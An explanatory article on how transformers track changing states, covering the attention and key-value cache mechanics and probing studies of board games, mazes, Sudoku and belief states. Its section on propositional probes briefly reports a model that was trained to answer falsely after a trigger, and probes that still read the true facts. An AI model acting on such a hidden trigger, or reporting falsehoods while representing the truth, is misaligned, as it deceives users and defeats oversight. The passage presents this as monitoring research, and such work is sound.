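# World models and state tracking in transformers: how attention and the key-value cache hold a changing state, and where they fail

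## How a transformer stores and reads its context

In language model research, state tracking means working out the current state of a described situation after a series of changes, such as which box holds a key after two people have moved it, or what value a variable has when a program reaches its last line. A language model receives the description as text and continues it piece by piece. It has no built-in slot for the key's current position, so if it answers correctly, it has learned some way to work out the position during training. Researchers say a network has a world model when it internally represents a domain's states and how they change, and uses that representation to produce its outputs.

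Most of this research concerns transformers, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The original design had an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the translation, but most of today's language models use only the decoder. A standard decoder keeps vectors for every past token and retrieves information from them, rather than keeping a running summary that it rewrites as the text goes on.

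### Tokens, layers and one attention head

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives the usual vocabulary size as 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, has 128,256.

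The model turns each token into a vector, which is 4,096 numbers long in Llama-3.1-8B. This is the initial value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other positions, and the feed-forward part (a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP) works on each position separately. Both parts add their results to the stream, so its earlier contents remain in the sum. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software uses those probabilities to pick the next token.

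Write $h_t^{(\ell)}$ for the residual stream at token $t$ after layer $\ell$, with $h_t^{(0)}$ for the initial vector. An attention head in layer $\ell$ takes the stream as the previous layer left it, normalises it to $\bar h_t$, and multiplies it by three learned matrices:

$$q_t = \bar h_t W_Q, \qquad k_t = \bar h_t W_K, \qquad v_t = \bar h_t W_V.$$

These are the query, the key and the value of token $t$. The head's output at token $t$ is a weighted average of values:

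$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} a_{tj}\, v_j, \qquad a_{tj} = \frac{\exp\!\left(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp\!\left(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}.$$

The fraction on the right is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. If three tokens have scaled scores of 2, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. $d_k$ is the number of entries in the key vector. Vaswani and colleagues divided the dot products by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because the dot product of two random vectors varies more as the vectors gain entries, and very large scores make the softmax's gradient almost zero, which hinders training.

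*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the operation as a content-addressable memory in which the keys are addresses, the query is a request, and the values are the stored contents. The memory returns an average of the values, weighted by how well each key matches the query. The condition $j \le t$ makes the attention causal. In practice, the software adds minus infinity to the score of every later token, so the softmax gives those tokens a weight of zero.

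Each layer runs many such heads in parallel and adds their combined output to the stream. Nothing in the formula so far depends on word order, so the model needs a separate source of position information. Many current models, including Llama, rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. A token's stored key therefore carries its position, while its stored value is not rotated.

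### One new token

Suppose the prompt has 100 tokens. The model processes all of them in one parallel pass, called the prefill, and every layer keeps the keys and values it computed. These stored vectors are the key-value (KV) cache. The software then picks token 101, and decoding begins.

The initial vector of token 101 enters layer 1. The layer computes a query, a key and a value for it and appends the key and value to its own part of the cache. It scores the query against all 101 keys and adds the weighted average of the 101 values, passed through an output matrix, to the residual stream at position 101. The feed-forward part then adds its output to the stream. Each later layer does the same with its own matrices and its own stored keys and values. After the last layer, the model computes the probabilities for token 102 from the stream at position 101. It discards the queries, since no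 later token uses them. Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) state in *Beyond Speedup* that the cache reduces the attention work for each new token from growing with the square of the text's length to growing in proportion to the length.

Adding token 101 does not change the cache entries of tokens 1 to 100. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*, proves this layer by layer. The initial vectors of the first 100 tokens depend only on those tokens and their positions, so a later token cannot alter them. If a layer's inputs at these positions are unchanged, its outputs there are unchanged too, because the causal mask gives token 101 zero weight at those positions and the layer's other operations treat each position separately. Those outputs are the next layer's inputs, so the same argument applies at every layer.

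The key of token 5 in layer 20 is final once the model has computed it. If later text shows that the sentence containing token 5 was false, the vectors for token 5 stay as they are. Any correction has to be stored in the vectors of later tokens, and attention at subsequent positions has to give those vectors more weight.

### What the early layers cannot read

The formula for a head has a consequence that is easy to miss. Keys and values in layer $\ell$ come from the residual stream as it stood *before* layer $\ell$. In Krishnamurthy's notation, slightly simplified,

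$$h_t^{(\ell)} = g^{(\ell)}\!\left(h_1^{(\ell-1)}, \dots, h_t^{(\ell-1)}\right),$$

where $g^{(\ell)}$ stands for everything layer $\ell$ does. Layer $\ell$ at a given token can read only what earlier tokens had computed before layer $\ell$. If the model works something out at token 5 in layer 20 of a 32-layer stack, layers 21 to 32 of the following tokens can read the result. Layers 1 to 20 of those tokens cannot, however many tokens later they come.

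Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, pointed out that during generation a transformer layer cannot use higher layers' results from earlier tokens, even though the model has already computed them. When token 101 enters layer 1, for example, the model has finished the top layers of token 5, but layer 1 cannot read them. The restriction comes from training, where a transformer uses its hardware well by computing layer 1 for all tokens of a passage at once, then layer 2 for all tokens, and so on. This works only if no layer needs a higher layer's result from an earlier token. Fan and colleagues built a variant without this restriction, in which every layer attends to a memory merged from all layers of the past tokens, but it has to process its training text token by token.

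This restriction can make a model interpret an ambiguous word inconsistently. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) discusses a short text in which a man called Fred takes a day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, gave advice on footwear that assumed a river bank. It was then asked whether Fred would find a cash machine at this bank, and answered that this was highly likely. Mozer and colleagues explain the reversal with experiments by Lepori and colleagues (2025) on Gemma2-9B, a smaller open-weight model. In that model, the vector at the word "bank" mixed both meanings in the shallow layers and settled on the river only in deeper layers.

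In Mozer and colleagues' diagram, the model resolves the word's meaning at layer 6, and they count layers 1 to 5 of all later tokens as unable to use the result. By the formula above, layer 6 of those tokens can't use it either if layer 6 produces the result. These layers process the word while its meaning is unresolved, so they can form a superficial link between banks and cash machines before the correct reading becomes available. The explanation fits the measurements on Gemma2-9B. It is a conjecture for Gemini, because nobody outside Google can inspect its layers. Mozer and colleagues add that newer and more powerful models make this error much less often.

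The same restriction matters more when one change builds on another. Each result must be computed at least one layer above the result it depends on, so the number of layers limits how many dependent updates the stack can hold. A result can return to the lower layers only if the model writes it out, because each emitted token enters at the bottom of the stack in the next step and is then available to every layer.

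### In what sense the cache is the model's state

In control theory, the state of a system is whatever one has to know about its past in order to predict how it will respond to the next input. Pakniyat shows that the KV cache meets this definition. Let $X_n$ be all the keys and values after $n$ tokens and $w$ the next token. Then

$$X_{n+1} = \varphi(X_n, w), \qquad z_{n+1} = \eta(X_n, w),$$

where $z_{n+1}$ are the scores from which the model derives its next-token probabilities, and $\varphi$ and $\eta$ are fixed functions. One could delete the text of the first $n$ tokens and carry on from the cache alone. Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues (2025), in *Bottlenecked Transformers*, describe decoding in the same way and call the cache the model's memory state.

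A recurrent neural network, the older kind of sequence model, also computes its next state from the old state and the new input. But it overwrites a fixed-size state at every step, so it has to compress what it has read. The transformer's state grows with every token, and its update only appends. Oomerjee and colleagues observe that the cache after 1,000 tokens contains the cache after 999 tokens, and so on back to the start. The cache is closer to a log of everything read than to a summary of the current state.

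The cache is a fixed function of the tokens, so calling it a state does not mean that it holds information missing from the text. Recomputing it from scratch with the same tokens, positions and attention mask gives the same vectors up to rounding. The mask must be the same because masks vary, and a different mask can produce different vectors from the same tokens. For example, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on its Llama 3 models, describes a training mask that blocks attention between different documents in one sequence.

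Published results differ on how much rounding changes a model's output when it uses the cache instead of recomputing keys and values. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the cache entirely redundant. They generated 30 tokens with and without it in six models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters, always taking the most probable token, and got identical text each time. In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) made the same comparison on school-level mathematics problems with LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B. They used 16-bit arithmetic and generated up to 128 new tokens, and every pair of runs diverged.

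The two results conflict less than the titles suggest. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a long sum affects its last digits, and the software adds in a different order when it uses the cache. The proof by Qasim and colleagues assumes that the order stays the same. Chodavarapu and Xu also count a pair of outputs as divergent if a single token differs, which rounding can cause when two candidate words are nearly tied. When they switched to 32-bit arithmetic, no tokens differed. Rounding can therefore change what a model writes, but it adds no information about the story.

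Besides the words themselves, the cache holds the results of computation already done on them. For example, if the sentence before "bank" mentions a fishing pole, the vectors for "bank" in the deeper layers reflect that, and a later token can use this information without recomputing it. How much the model stores this way before it is needed is an empirical question.

### How large the cache is

Each layer stores one key and one value per token for each of its key-value heads. With $L$ layers, $n_{kv}$ key-value heads, vectors of length $d_{head}$ and $b$ bytes per number, a token costs

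$$2 \times L \times n_{kv} \times d_{head} \times b \text{ bytes}.$$

A configuration table in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) lists Llama-3.1-8B with 32 layers, 8 key-value heads, key and value vectors of length 128, and 16-bit (2-byte) numbers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the same layer and head counts for the 8-billion-parameter model. The cache therefore takes $2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 131{,}072$ bytes, or 128 KiB, per token, and 1 GiB for a text of 8,192 tokens. At the model's maximum of 131,072 tokens, it takes 16 GiB, about as much as the model's 8 billion parameters in the same number format.

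Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads in each layer, and each group of four shares one key-value head. Meta's engineers chose this arrangement, called grouped-query attention, partly to shrink the cache. If each query head had its own key and value, each token would take up 512 KiB in the cache.

Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 128,256 takes 17 bits. The key-value cache stores about 60,000 times as many bits for each token, all computed from that token and the ones before it. Within a single layer, however, the cache holds only 2,048 numbers per token, keys and values combined, compared with 4,096 in the residual stream. Later positions can read a past token's residual stream only through these key and value projections.

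Qasim and colleagues propose saving memory by storing one residual vector per token and recomputing keys and values when the model needs them. For Google's Gemma 3-4B, this reduces storage from 136 KB to 5 KB per token. The order of the layers limits how far the recomputation can be reduced. The model computes layer 20's keys from the residual stream just before that layer, so it must rerun the layers in between to get them from a vector saved at the bottom of the stack.

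### Layers that store the past differently

Many recent models are hybrids, in which only some layers keep keys and values for the whole text. A sliding-window layer attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens and can drop everything older. In Gemma 3-4B, 29 of the 34 layers use a sliding window and 5 attend to the full text. Once a token has left the window, only those five layers still need its keys and values, which reduces the memory it takes up from 136 KiB to 20 KiB. Older information can still reach a sliding-window layer indirectly, through tokens inside the window that incorporated it when they were processed.

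A linear-attention layer keeps no list of tokens. In its simplest form, each head has a square matrix $S$, adds the product of each new key and value to it, and multiplies it by the query to read it:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t^{\top} v_t, \qquad o_t = q_t S_t.$$

With vectors of length 128, this matrix has 16,384 entries, as many numbers as the keys and values of 64 tokens, and its size doesn't grow with the text. Past tokens get mixed together in it, and many variants also let old content fade or replace it. State-space layers, a related design, also carry a fixed-size state from one token to the next within the same layer, as Mozer and colleagues show in a diagram. A running total can then pass from token to token within a single layer instead of moving up through the layers. In models with such layers, the internal state consists of these matrices and the KV cache, and only the attention layers'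 old entries are permanent.

### The cache and the world state

World state means the facts about the described situation that hold at a given point in the text. In the story "The key is in the red box. Ann moves the key to the blue box," the second sentence changes the key's location. The cache still holds the vectors for "red" unchanged, followed by the vectors for "blue". The model may compute the new location at some token and store it, work it out only when a question comes, or do neither and guess from word associations. The existence of a cache is compatible with all three.

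When the text doesn't settle the current state, the useful quantity is a belief state, a probability distribution over the possible current states given the text so far. Mozer and colleagues give an example in which a user asked Gemini 3 (Fast) to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". The model answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41, and then "higher" to 70. After the second answer, only the numbers from 1 to 40 were possible. Both earlier answers were in the model's context when it gave the third, so it had the information to rule out "higher". This is a single transcript, and other models may have been trained to avoid this failure, but it shows that a model can have the history in context and still fail to act on the state it implies.

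Researchers mostly use two tools to find out what a model has computed. The first is a linear probe, a linear classifier or regression trained to read a property from the model's activations. For the story above, one could write 1,000 variants with different names and wordings, half of them ending with the key in the red box. One would then record the residual stream $h$ at the last token in layer 15 and fit a weight vector $u$ and a constant $c$ so that $u \cdot h + c$ is positive when the key is in the red box. If the rule also works on new stories, layer 15 encodes the key's location in a form that a weighted sum can recover.

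The restriction to a weighted sum matters because a sufficiently powerful classifier could do the state tracking itself. The text determines the state, so such a classifier could compute it from almost any representation that preserves the words. A linear probe has little capacity to do this, but its success doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. The experimenter runs the model on two texts, one ending with the key in the red box and the other with it in the blue box, and saves the activations from the first run. During the second run, the experimenter replaces the activations at one layer and token with the saved ones. If the model then answers "red" instead of "blue", those activations have a causal effect on the answer. Repeating this across layers and tokens shows where the effect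 is strong.

The meaning of such a map depends on how much the experimenter replaced. Qasim and colleagues transferred residual streams between runs on different tasks and found no difference between the patched and original output distributions at any layer. This is expected if the patch covers every position, because the streams at one layer determine everything above it. Chodavarapu and Xu patched the residual stream to undo the rounding differences between their cached and uncached runs, but recovered less than 1% of the divergence in the median case. They conclude that the cause is in the cache. The patch probably failed because a patch applied during decoding leaves the keys and values of earlier tokens in place, and later tokens keep reading them. A failed patch at the current token is therefore weak evidence that the model has not computed a fact, because it may have stored that fact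 many tokens earlier.

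## Reading a board, a map or a belief out of a model's activations

A conventional board-game program stores the position in an array that a programmer can print after every move. A transformer trained on lists of moves has no such array, so if it tracks the board at all, it does so somewhere in its activations. Researchers have to decide in advance what would count as finding the board there.

### Criteria for a world model

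Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a definition that experimenters can test. They split the network into two functions. The first, $f_1$, turns the input into internal activations, and the second, $f_2$, turns those activations into the output. The input itself comes from a world $W$ through an observation function $\alpha$. In a board game, $W$ is the game on the table and $\alpha$ writes down its moves. The activations contain a world model $M$ if there are two functions $\varphi$ and $g$ such that, for every state $w$ of the world,

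$$\varphi(w) = g\big(f_1(\alpha(w))\big).$$

The function $\varphi$ computes $M$ directly from the world, and $g$ computes it from the activations. If $M$ is the contents of the 64 squares of a board, $\varphi$ takes them from the board and $g$ is a probe. Both functions have to be simple, because otherwise one could choose any $g$ and define $M$ as its output.

Further conditions rule out trivial cases. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function recovers $M$ from the raw input. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg apply this condition to Gurnee and Tegmark's (2023) finding that language models' activations contain linear representations of geography. Simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of such facts, so the network may have added little. A world model is *emergent* if no simple function recovers $M$ from the output either. A network that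 labels reviews as positive or negative must represent sentiment to produce its output, so that representation is not emergent.

The *causal* condition connects $M$ to what the network does. For some aspect $h$ of the output, such as the set of moves it rates as likely, there must be a function $\varphi_2$ with

$$h\big(f_2(z)\big) = \varphi_2\big(g(z)\big)$$

for the activations $z$. Someone who edits $M$ inside the network can then predict how that aspect of the output will change. If $M$ determines the entire output, the model is causally complete, which Li, Viégas and Wattenberg expect only in synthetic tasks. They also allow for *local* world models, which hold for some inputs and not for others, and suspect that general-purpose systems have nothing better.

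This definition requires the network to represent only the current state, though many people use "world model" to include how actions change that state. It also depends on the network's internals rather than its performance, so a lookup table could predict every position in noughts and crosses perfectly without containing a model of the game.

### Othello-GPT

Toshniwal and colleagues (2021) trained a language model on chess transcripts and found that it mostly predicted legal moves, but they did not look for the board in its activations. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, looked for the board in a model trained on Othello, which has simpler rules. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the player then flips the trapped discs. The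 list of moves records where discs were placed but not which discs were flipped.

Li and colleagues trained an 8-layer transformer with a 512-number residual stream on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each move is one of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. They gave the model neither the rules nor any information that a board exists. On new games, its most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy without any game that opens with C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on complete test games was 0.02%.

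They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the residual stream. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer got 1.7% wrong at the best layer. When the same nonlinear probes were trained on a randomly initialised network, their error never fell below 25%.

Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, was not convinced by the nonlinear probes, since such a probe might decode the moves and compute the board itself. The random network partly answers this objection, because its activations also contain the moves in scrambled form, and the probe did poorly on them. But training might make the moves easier to decode without making the model represent the board.

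The interventions are better evidence. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations at the latest move by gradient descent until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black at E6. They did this at successive layers up to the top, then compared the model's highest-rated moves with the legal moves on the edited board. With the edit, the model averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves among its top choices and legal moves it left out. Without the edit, it averaged 2.68 errors against the same board. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach, averaging 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it.

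Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict the wrong variable. The model encodes each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. The table gives the accuracy they report for each kind of probe at its best layer, using the model weights that Li and colleagues had released.

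| Method | Squares classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Most common content for that square and move number | 61.8% |
| Linear probe for black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe for black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe for mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The mine/yours and black/white encodings contain the same information given whose turn it is, but a linear probe cannot convert one into the other. If "mine" is +1 and "yours" is −1, and black's turn is +1 and white's is −1, then a disc is black when the product of the two numbers is +1. No weighted sum can compute that product. In Li and colleagues' data, about 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that found every empty square and guessed the colour of the others would score about 76%, close to what the linear probes for black and white achieved. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, which is why it succeeded.

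The linear encoding also made the intervention much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the residual stream at each layer, with no gradient descent. The model made 0.10 errors per position after they flipped a disc this way and 0.02 after they erased one, compared with about 2.7 without the edit in both cases. Mitchell changed her mind about the evidence after this paper, and after she and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove it.

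Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extend the result to other architectures. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and report that all of them learned similar features of the board. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) simplifies the description of how the board is encoded. Because square and colour are distinct concepts, it uses probes that treat them as two factors, instead of a separate direction for each of the 192 combinations of square and content.

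### The model works out the board again at every move

Othello-GPT cannot keep one board and update it after each move, as a person following a game does, because of the restriction on lower layers described in the previous section. Suppose layer 5 of the model's eight layers completes the board at move 20. At move 21, only layers 6 and above can read it. If layer 6 then completes the next board, only layers 7 and 8 can read that one at move 22. If this continues, layer 8 completes the board at move 23, and no layer can read it at move 24. Nanda and colleagues point out that this procedure would need 60 layers, one for each move in the longest game.

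At each new move, therefore, the model has to derive the board from the vectors of all earlier moves in parallel. Nanda and colleagues traced how it does this for empty squares. A square is empty if no player has placed a disc there, so one pass of attention over the move tokens is enough to identify it. Heads in the first layer copy to the current position information about which squares have appeared among the moves. A probe separates empty from occupied squares with 76.8% accuracy before this attention step and 98.9% directly after it.

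Disc colours take longer to work out because they depend on flips, which in turn depend on earlier colours. Some heads attend only to every second move, and so only to one player's moves. Nanda and colleagues also found a direction for the discs that the latest move flipped, which a linear probe reads well from the middle layers on. This direction seems to represent the difference between the old board and the new one. A step-by-step procedure would need that difference, but the transformer can't apply such differences one after another, and Nanda and colleagues call the finding unexpected.

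Li and colleagues' interventions fit this account. When they changed the model's representation of a square at only one layer, the next layer partly restored the original content, because attention could still read the earlier moves' vectors. They therefore had to repeat the edit at successive layers.

Earlier positions may supply more than the moves themselves. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a write-up of a bachelor's thesis, proposes that the attention layers copy each square's colour from previous moves, though it calls this a rough approximation. Each attention layer can read only what lower layers computed at those earlier positions, so the model would be reusing provisional estimates of the colours rather than a finished board.

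### One board or many local rules

The model has eight layers to work out the flips from up to 60 moves. Lin and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, conjecture that it does this by adding up many independent rules, each about a small part of the board and each only usually right. A companion note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, describes one such rule. If a player has put a disc on A4, and B4 and C4 are not empty, the model shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is wrong when B4 or C4 is "mine", and the model then needs more layers to reach the correct colour. Lin and colleagues also saw the probes' estimates for many squares rise and fall from layer to layer, as one would expect if the model were combining fallible rules that sometimes conflict.

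Their largest body of evidence concerns neurons in the feed-forward layers. A move in Othello is legal if at least one of several line patterns is present, such as two opposing discs followed by one of the player's own. The board has 1,036 such patterns. Lin and colleagues found 610 neurons that are each active almost exactly when one of a small group of patterns is present, all of which make the same move legal. Neurons of this kind in three of the later layers cover 75.2% of all patterns at a very strict threshold and 90.6% under a looser criterion. Switching off one such neuron in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by 1.5% on average and barely changed the probabilities of other moves. Switching off a neuron in the last layer raised the probability of its move by 15%, so those neurons suppress their moves. Lin and colleagues suggest that this evens out the probabilities,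 because moves in the training games were chosen at random from the legal ones.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) searches the model's neurons systematically by fitting decision trees, at most four questions deep, that predict each neuron's activation from the state of the board.

These neurons are weaker evidence for the conjecture than one might expect from their number. The model must work out the board from the moves, and then the legal moves from the board. The pattern neurons do the second step, where the rules of Othello require checking lines one by one, and they depend on the board already being available. The disputed claim is about the first step, for which the published evidence consists of one worked-out rule, the fluctuating estimates, and a generalisation from them. Lin and colleagues say they cannot rule out a succinct algorithm running alongside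 the rules.

Readers of the post replied that any fast parallel computation looks like this inside. A circuit that adds two numbers in a fixed number of steps also consists of many local checks, with no visible loop. One reader argued that the architecture leaves few alternatives, because a module that decided all flips would need its own earlier results as input, and a transformer can only give it half-finished ones. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* reports what its author calls mild evidence against the role that Lin and colleagues assign to individual neurons, but the author's theory of how the feed-forward layers compute flips failed its test.

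Both sides accept that the board is decodable and that editing it changes the moves. That meets Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's criteria for a world model, which place no condition on how $f_1$ computes $M$. Mitchell thinks a world model should also be compressed and easy to adapt, and a set of rules tied to particular squares would be useless on a 10×10 board. The interventions on unreachable boards do not settle the disagreement, because they overwrite the board the model has computed and test only how it uses the new one to choose moves. Lin and colleagues propose two relevant tests: examining the rare positions in which the model errs, and rebuilding the model by hand from the rules found so far.

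The model also seems to find some legal moves without first computing the full board. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which the board first becomes fully decodable with the layer at which the correct moves appear. From about move 30, the midpoint of the game, the moves sometimes appear first, and this happens more often towards the end. As the board fills up, each remaining empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a cruder shortcut might be enough. Editing the board in this part of the game still changed the predictions as intended, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without the edit. The board therefore affects the model's predictions even late in the game, but the model probably has other ways to find a legal move.

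### Chess, mazes and Sudoku

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) applied linear probes to a model trained on real chess games, written out one character at a time. The probes recovered the pieces on the board, and editing the activations along the probes' directions changed the model's internal board and its moves. The model also encoded an estimate of the players' skill, which helps predict a player's next move. Adding a skill vector to the activations raised the model's win rate by up to 2.6 times. A skill estimate would not help a model trained on random Othello moves, because those moves don't depend on skill.

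A maze does not change, so the task is to build a map. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, trained 6-layer transformers of about 19 million parameters on small mazes. The prompt lists the open connections between neighbouring cells in random order, each followed by a semicolon, then the start and the target, and the model has to write the path. The two best models solved 96.6% and 94.3% of their mazes.

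In both models, heads in the first layer attend from each semicolon back to the two cells just named and combine them into a vector at the semicolon that represents their connection. These vectors are spread over the whole prompt, and the model can read the map from them through attention when it later writes the path. To edit a connection, Spies and colleagues therefore had to change the activations at all semicolons. In Othello, editing the latest token position was enough, because the model assembles the current board there.

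Spies and colleagues located the connections with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn without labels to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large set. One of the two models used a single feature per connection, while the other combined a generic "semicolon" feature with a specific one. An earlier project had trained linear probes on similar models but could not change their behaviour with the directions it found. Spies and colleagues suspect that this two-part code was the reason, since moving along a probe's single direction would also disturb the generic feature. Turning a connection on changed the chosen path more reliably than turning one off.

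Sudoku is another case in which a model uses different variables than a person would pick. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, presented at ICML in 2026, trained an 8-layer transformer on step-by-step Sudoku solutions. The model organises the state by rows, columns and boxes, the 27 groups in which every digit must appear exactly once, rather than by which digit is in each cell.

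This code suits the task because a 7 can go into an empty cell only if the cell's row, column and box do not yet contain one, and a model can check this from three facts about groups. These facts don't determine where the existing digits are, because a 7 in row 3 and a 7 in column 5 need not be the same 7. When only one digit remains possible for a cell (a "naked single"), a dedicated neuron in the last feed-forward layer detects this and promotes that digit. The paper presents this as a complete account of one solving step, from the representation to the decision.

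### Beliefs as points in a triangle

In all these tasks, the text determines the state. When the text leaves the state uncertain, the best a predictor can do is maintain a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible state. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai and colleagues asked whether transformers represent these probabilities. They used hidden Markov processes, which move between a few hidden states and emit a token with each move. The observer sees only the tokens.

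One of their examples repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. Its three states are named after what the process will emit next, so state 0 always emits a 0. An observer who has seen nothing gives each state a probability of 1/3. If the observer then sees a 1, either the process was in state 1 and is now in state R, or it was in state R and is now in state 0. The first explanation is twice as likely, so the belief is 2/3 for R and 1/3 for state 0. If a second 1 follows, the process must have been in R, since state 0 cannot emit a 1, so it is now in state 0. If a 0 follows instead, states 0 and 1 are equally likely.

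In general, let $b$ be the row of current probabilities and let $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ be the probability that a process in state $i$ emits token $x$ and moves to state $j$. Bayes' rule gives the new belief

$$b' = \frac{b\,T^{(x)}}{b\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the probabilities sum to 1. With three states, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. Mathematicians call this triangle a simplex, and each new token moves the belief to another point in it.

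To keep predicting well, a model has to track more than the probabilities of the next token. In the example, the next token is equally likely to be a 0 or a 1 both for an observer who has just seen the tokens 1 and 0 and for one who is certain of state R. But from R the token after next is always a 0, whereas after 1 and 0 it is a 1 whenever the next token is a 0. A model that merged the two beliefs would predict the next token equally well but make worse predictions one step later.

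Shai and colleagues chose a three-state process for which an observer's possible beliefs about the current state form a fractal, whose infinitely fine detail a network is unlikely to match by accident. They trained a 4-layer transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream on the process's output, then fitted a linear regression from the final residual stream to the three belief probabilities, which can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The fitted points reproduced the fractal. Early in training they lacked its fine detail, which emerged gradually. When the researchers shuffled which input belonged to which belief, the regression mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle, so the regression's flexibility does not explain the fit.

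In other experiments, the belief geometry was poorly represented in the last layer and spread across earlier ones. Shai and colleagues expected this where several beliefs imply the same next token, because the last layer can predict that token without distinguishing between them. They found that the beliefs are present in the activations, but had not tested whether the model moves from one belief to the next by the rule above.

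Exact belief updating would have the same obstacle as tracking the Othello board, since each belief depends on the one before. Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) study this problem, mainly in one-layer transformers, in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*. An attention head can only add up contributions from past tokens, so it performs a parallel, partial version of Bayesian updating. They modified the equations for optimal prediction to include this constraint, which let them predict the attention pattern and the shape of the representation in detail. In deeper models, later layers refine the first approximation.

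This account is also relevant to whether such a belief model is learned in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's sense. They warn that a short window of observations often contains the full state of a dynamical system. If a weighted sum over recent tokens gets close to the true belief, a regression on the raw tokens would be a stricter baseline than shuffled labels. Only the part of the pattern that this regression misses would then count as learned by the network.

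### Pretrained language models

Each model discussed so far learned a single domain. A model trained on general text has no fixed list of squares to probe, and the relevant facts change with every prompt. In an early study, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) fine-tuned two language models on descriptions of actions in small artificial worlds and found that the models' activations at least weakly encoded the resulting state. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg use this result as their example of a local world model, because nothing indicates that the representation matters for text on other subjects.

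Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, extract the state from a model's activations as a list of propositions, such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse). Given a text in which Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist, one set of probes finds names and occupations at individual tokens. A second step compares the activations to determine which name goes with which occupation. The researchers trained the probes on simple template sentences, and the probes still worked when the texts were rewritten as short stories or translated into Spanish. The set of predicates and possible values was fixed in advance, so the method cannot detect facts outside that set.

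The decoded propositions stayed correct in three settings where the model's answers did not: when the prompt contained an instruction to answer falsely, when researchers had trained the model to give wrong answers after a trigger, and when gender stereotypes distorted its answers. So a wrong answer does not prove that the model failed to represent the facts. These results also mean that the answers in these cases did not depend on the decoded state in the way the causal condition requires.

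### What a probe can establish

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe learns by itself rather than reads from the activations. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, they assign each word in the vocabulary a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict that label. The labels have no linguistic content, so a probe that predicts them well has memorised which word gets which. They call the difference between accuracy on the real task and on the random one selectivity, and it is a better guide to what the activations encode than accuracy alone.

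Another control keeps the labels but replaces the network with a random one, as Li and colleagues did for Othello, to show how much a probe can extract from input that the random network has merely scrambled. These baselines need checking too, because Nanda and colleagues report 34% to 37% accuracy for a linear probe on a random network, although always answering "empty" would be right for about 53% of squares. Their 61.8% baseline, which uses only the square and the move number, is a more useful comparison.

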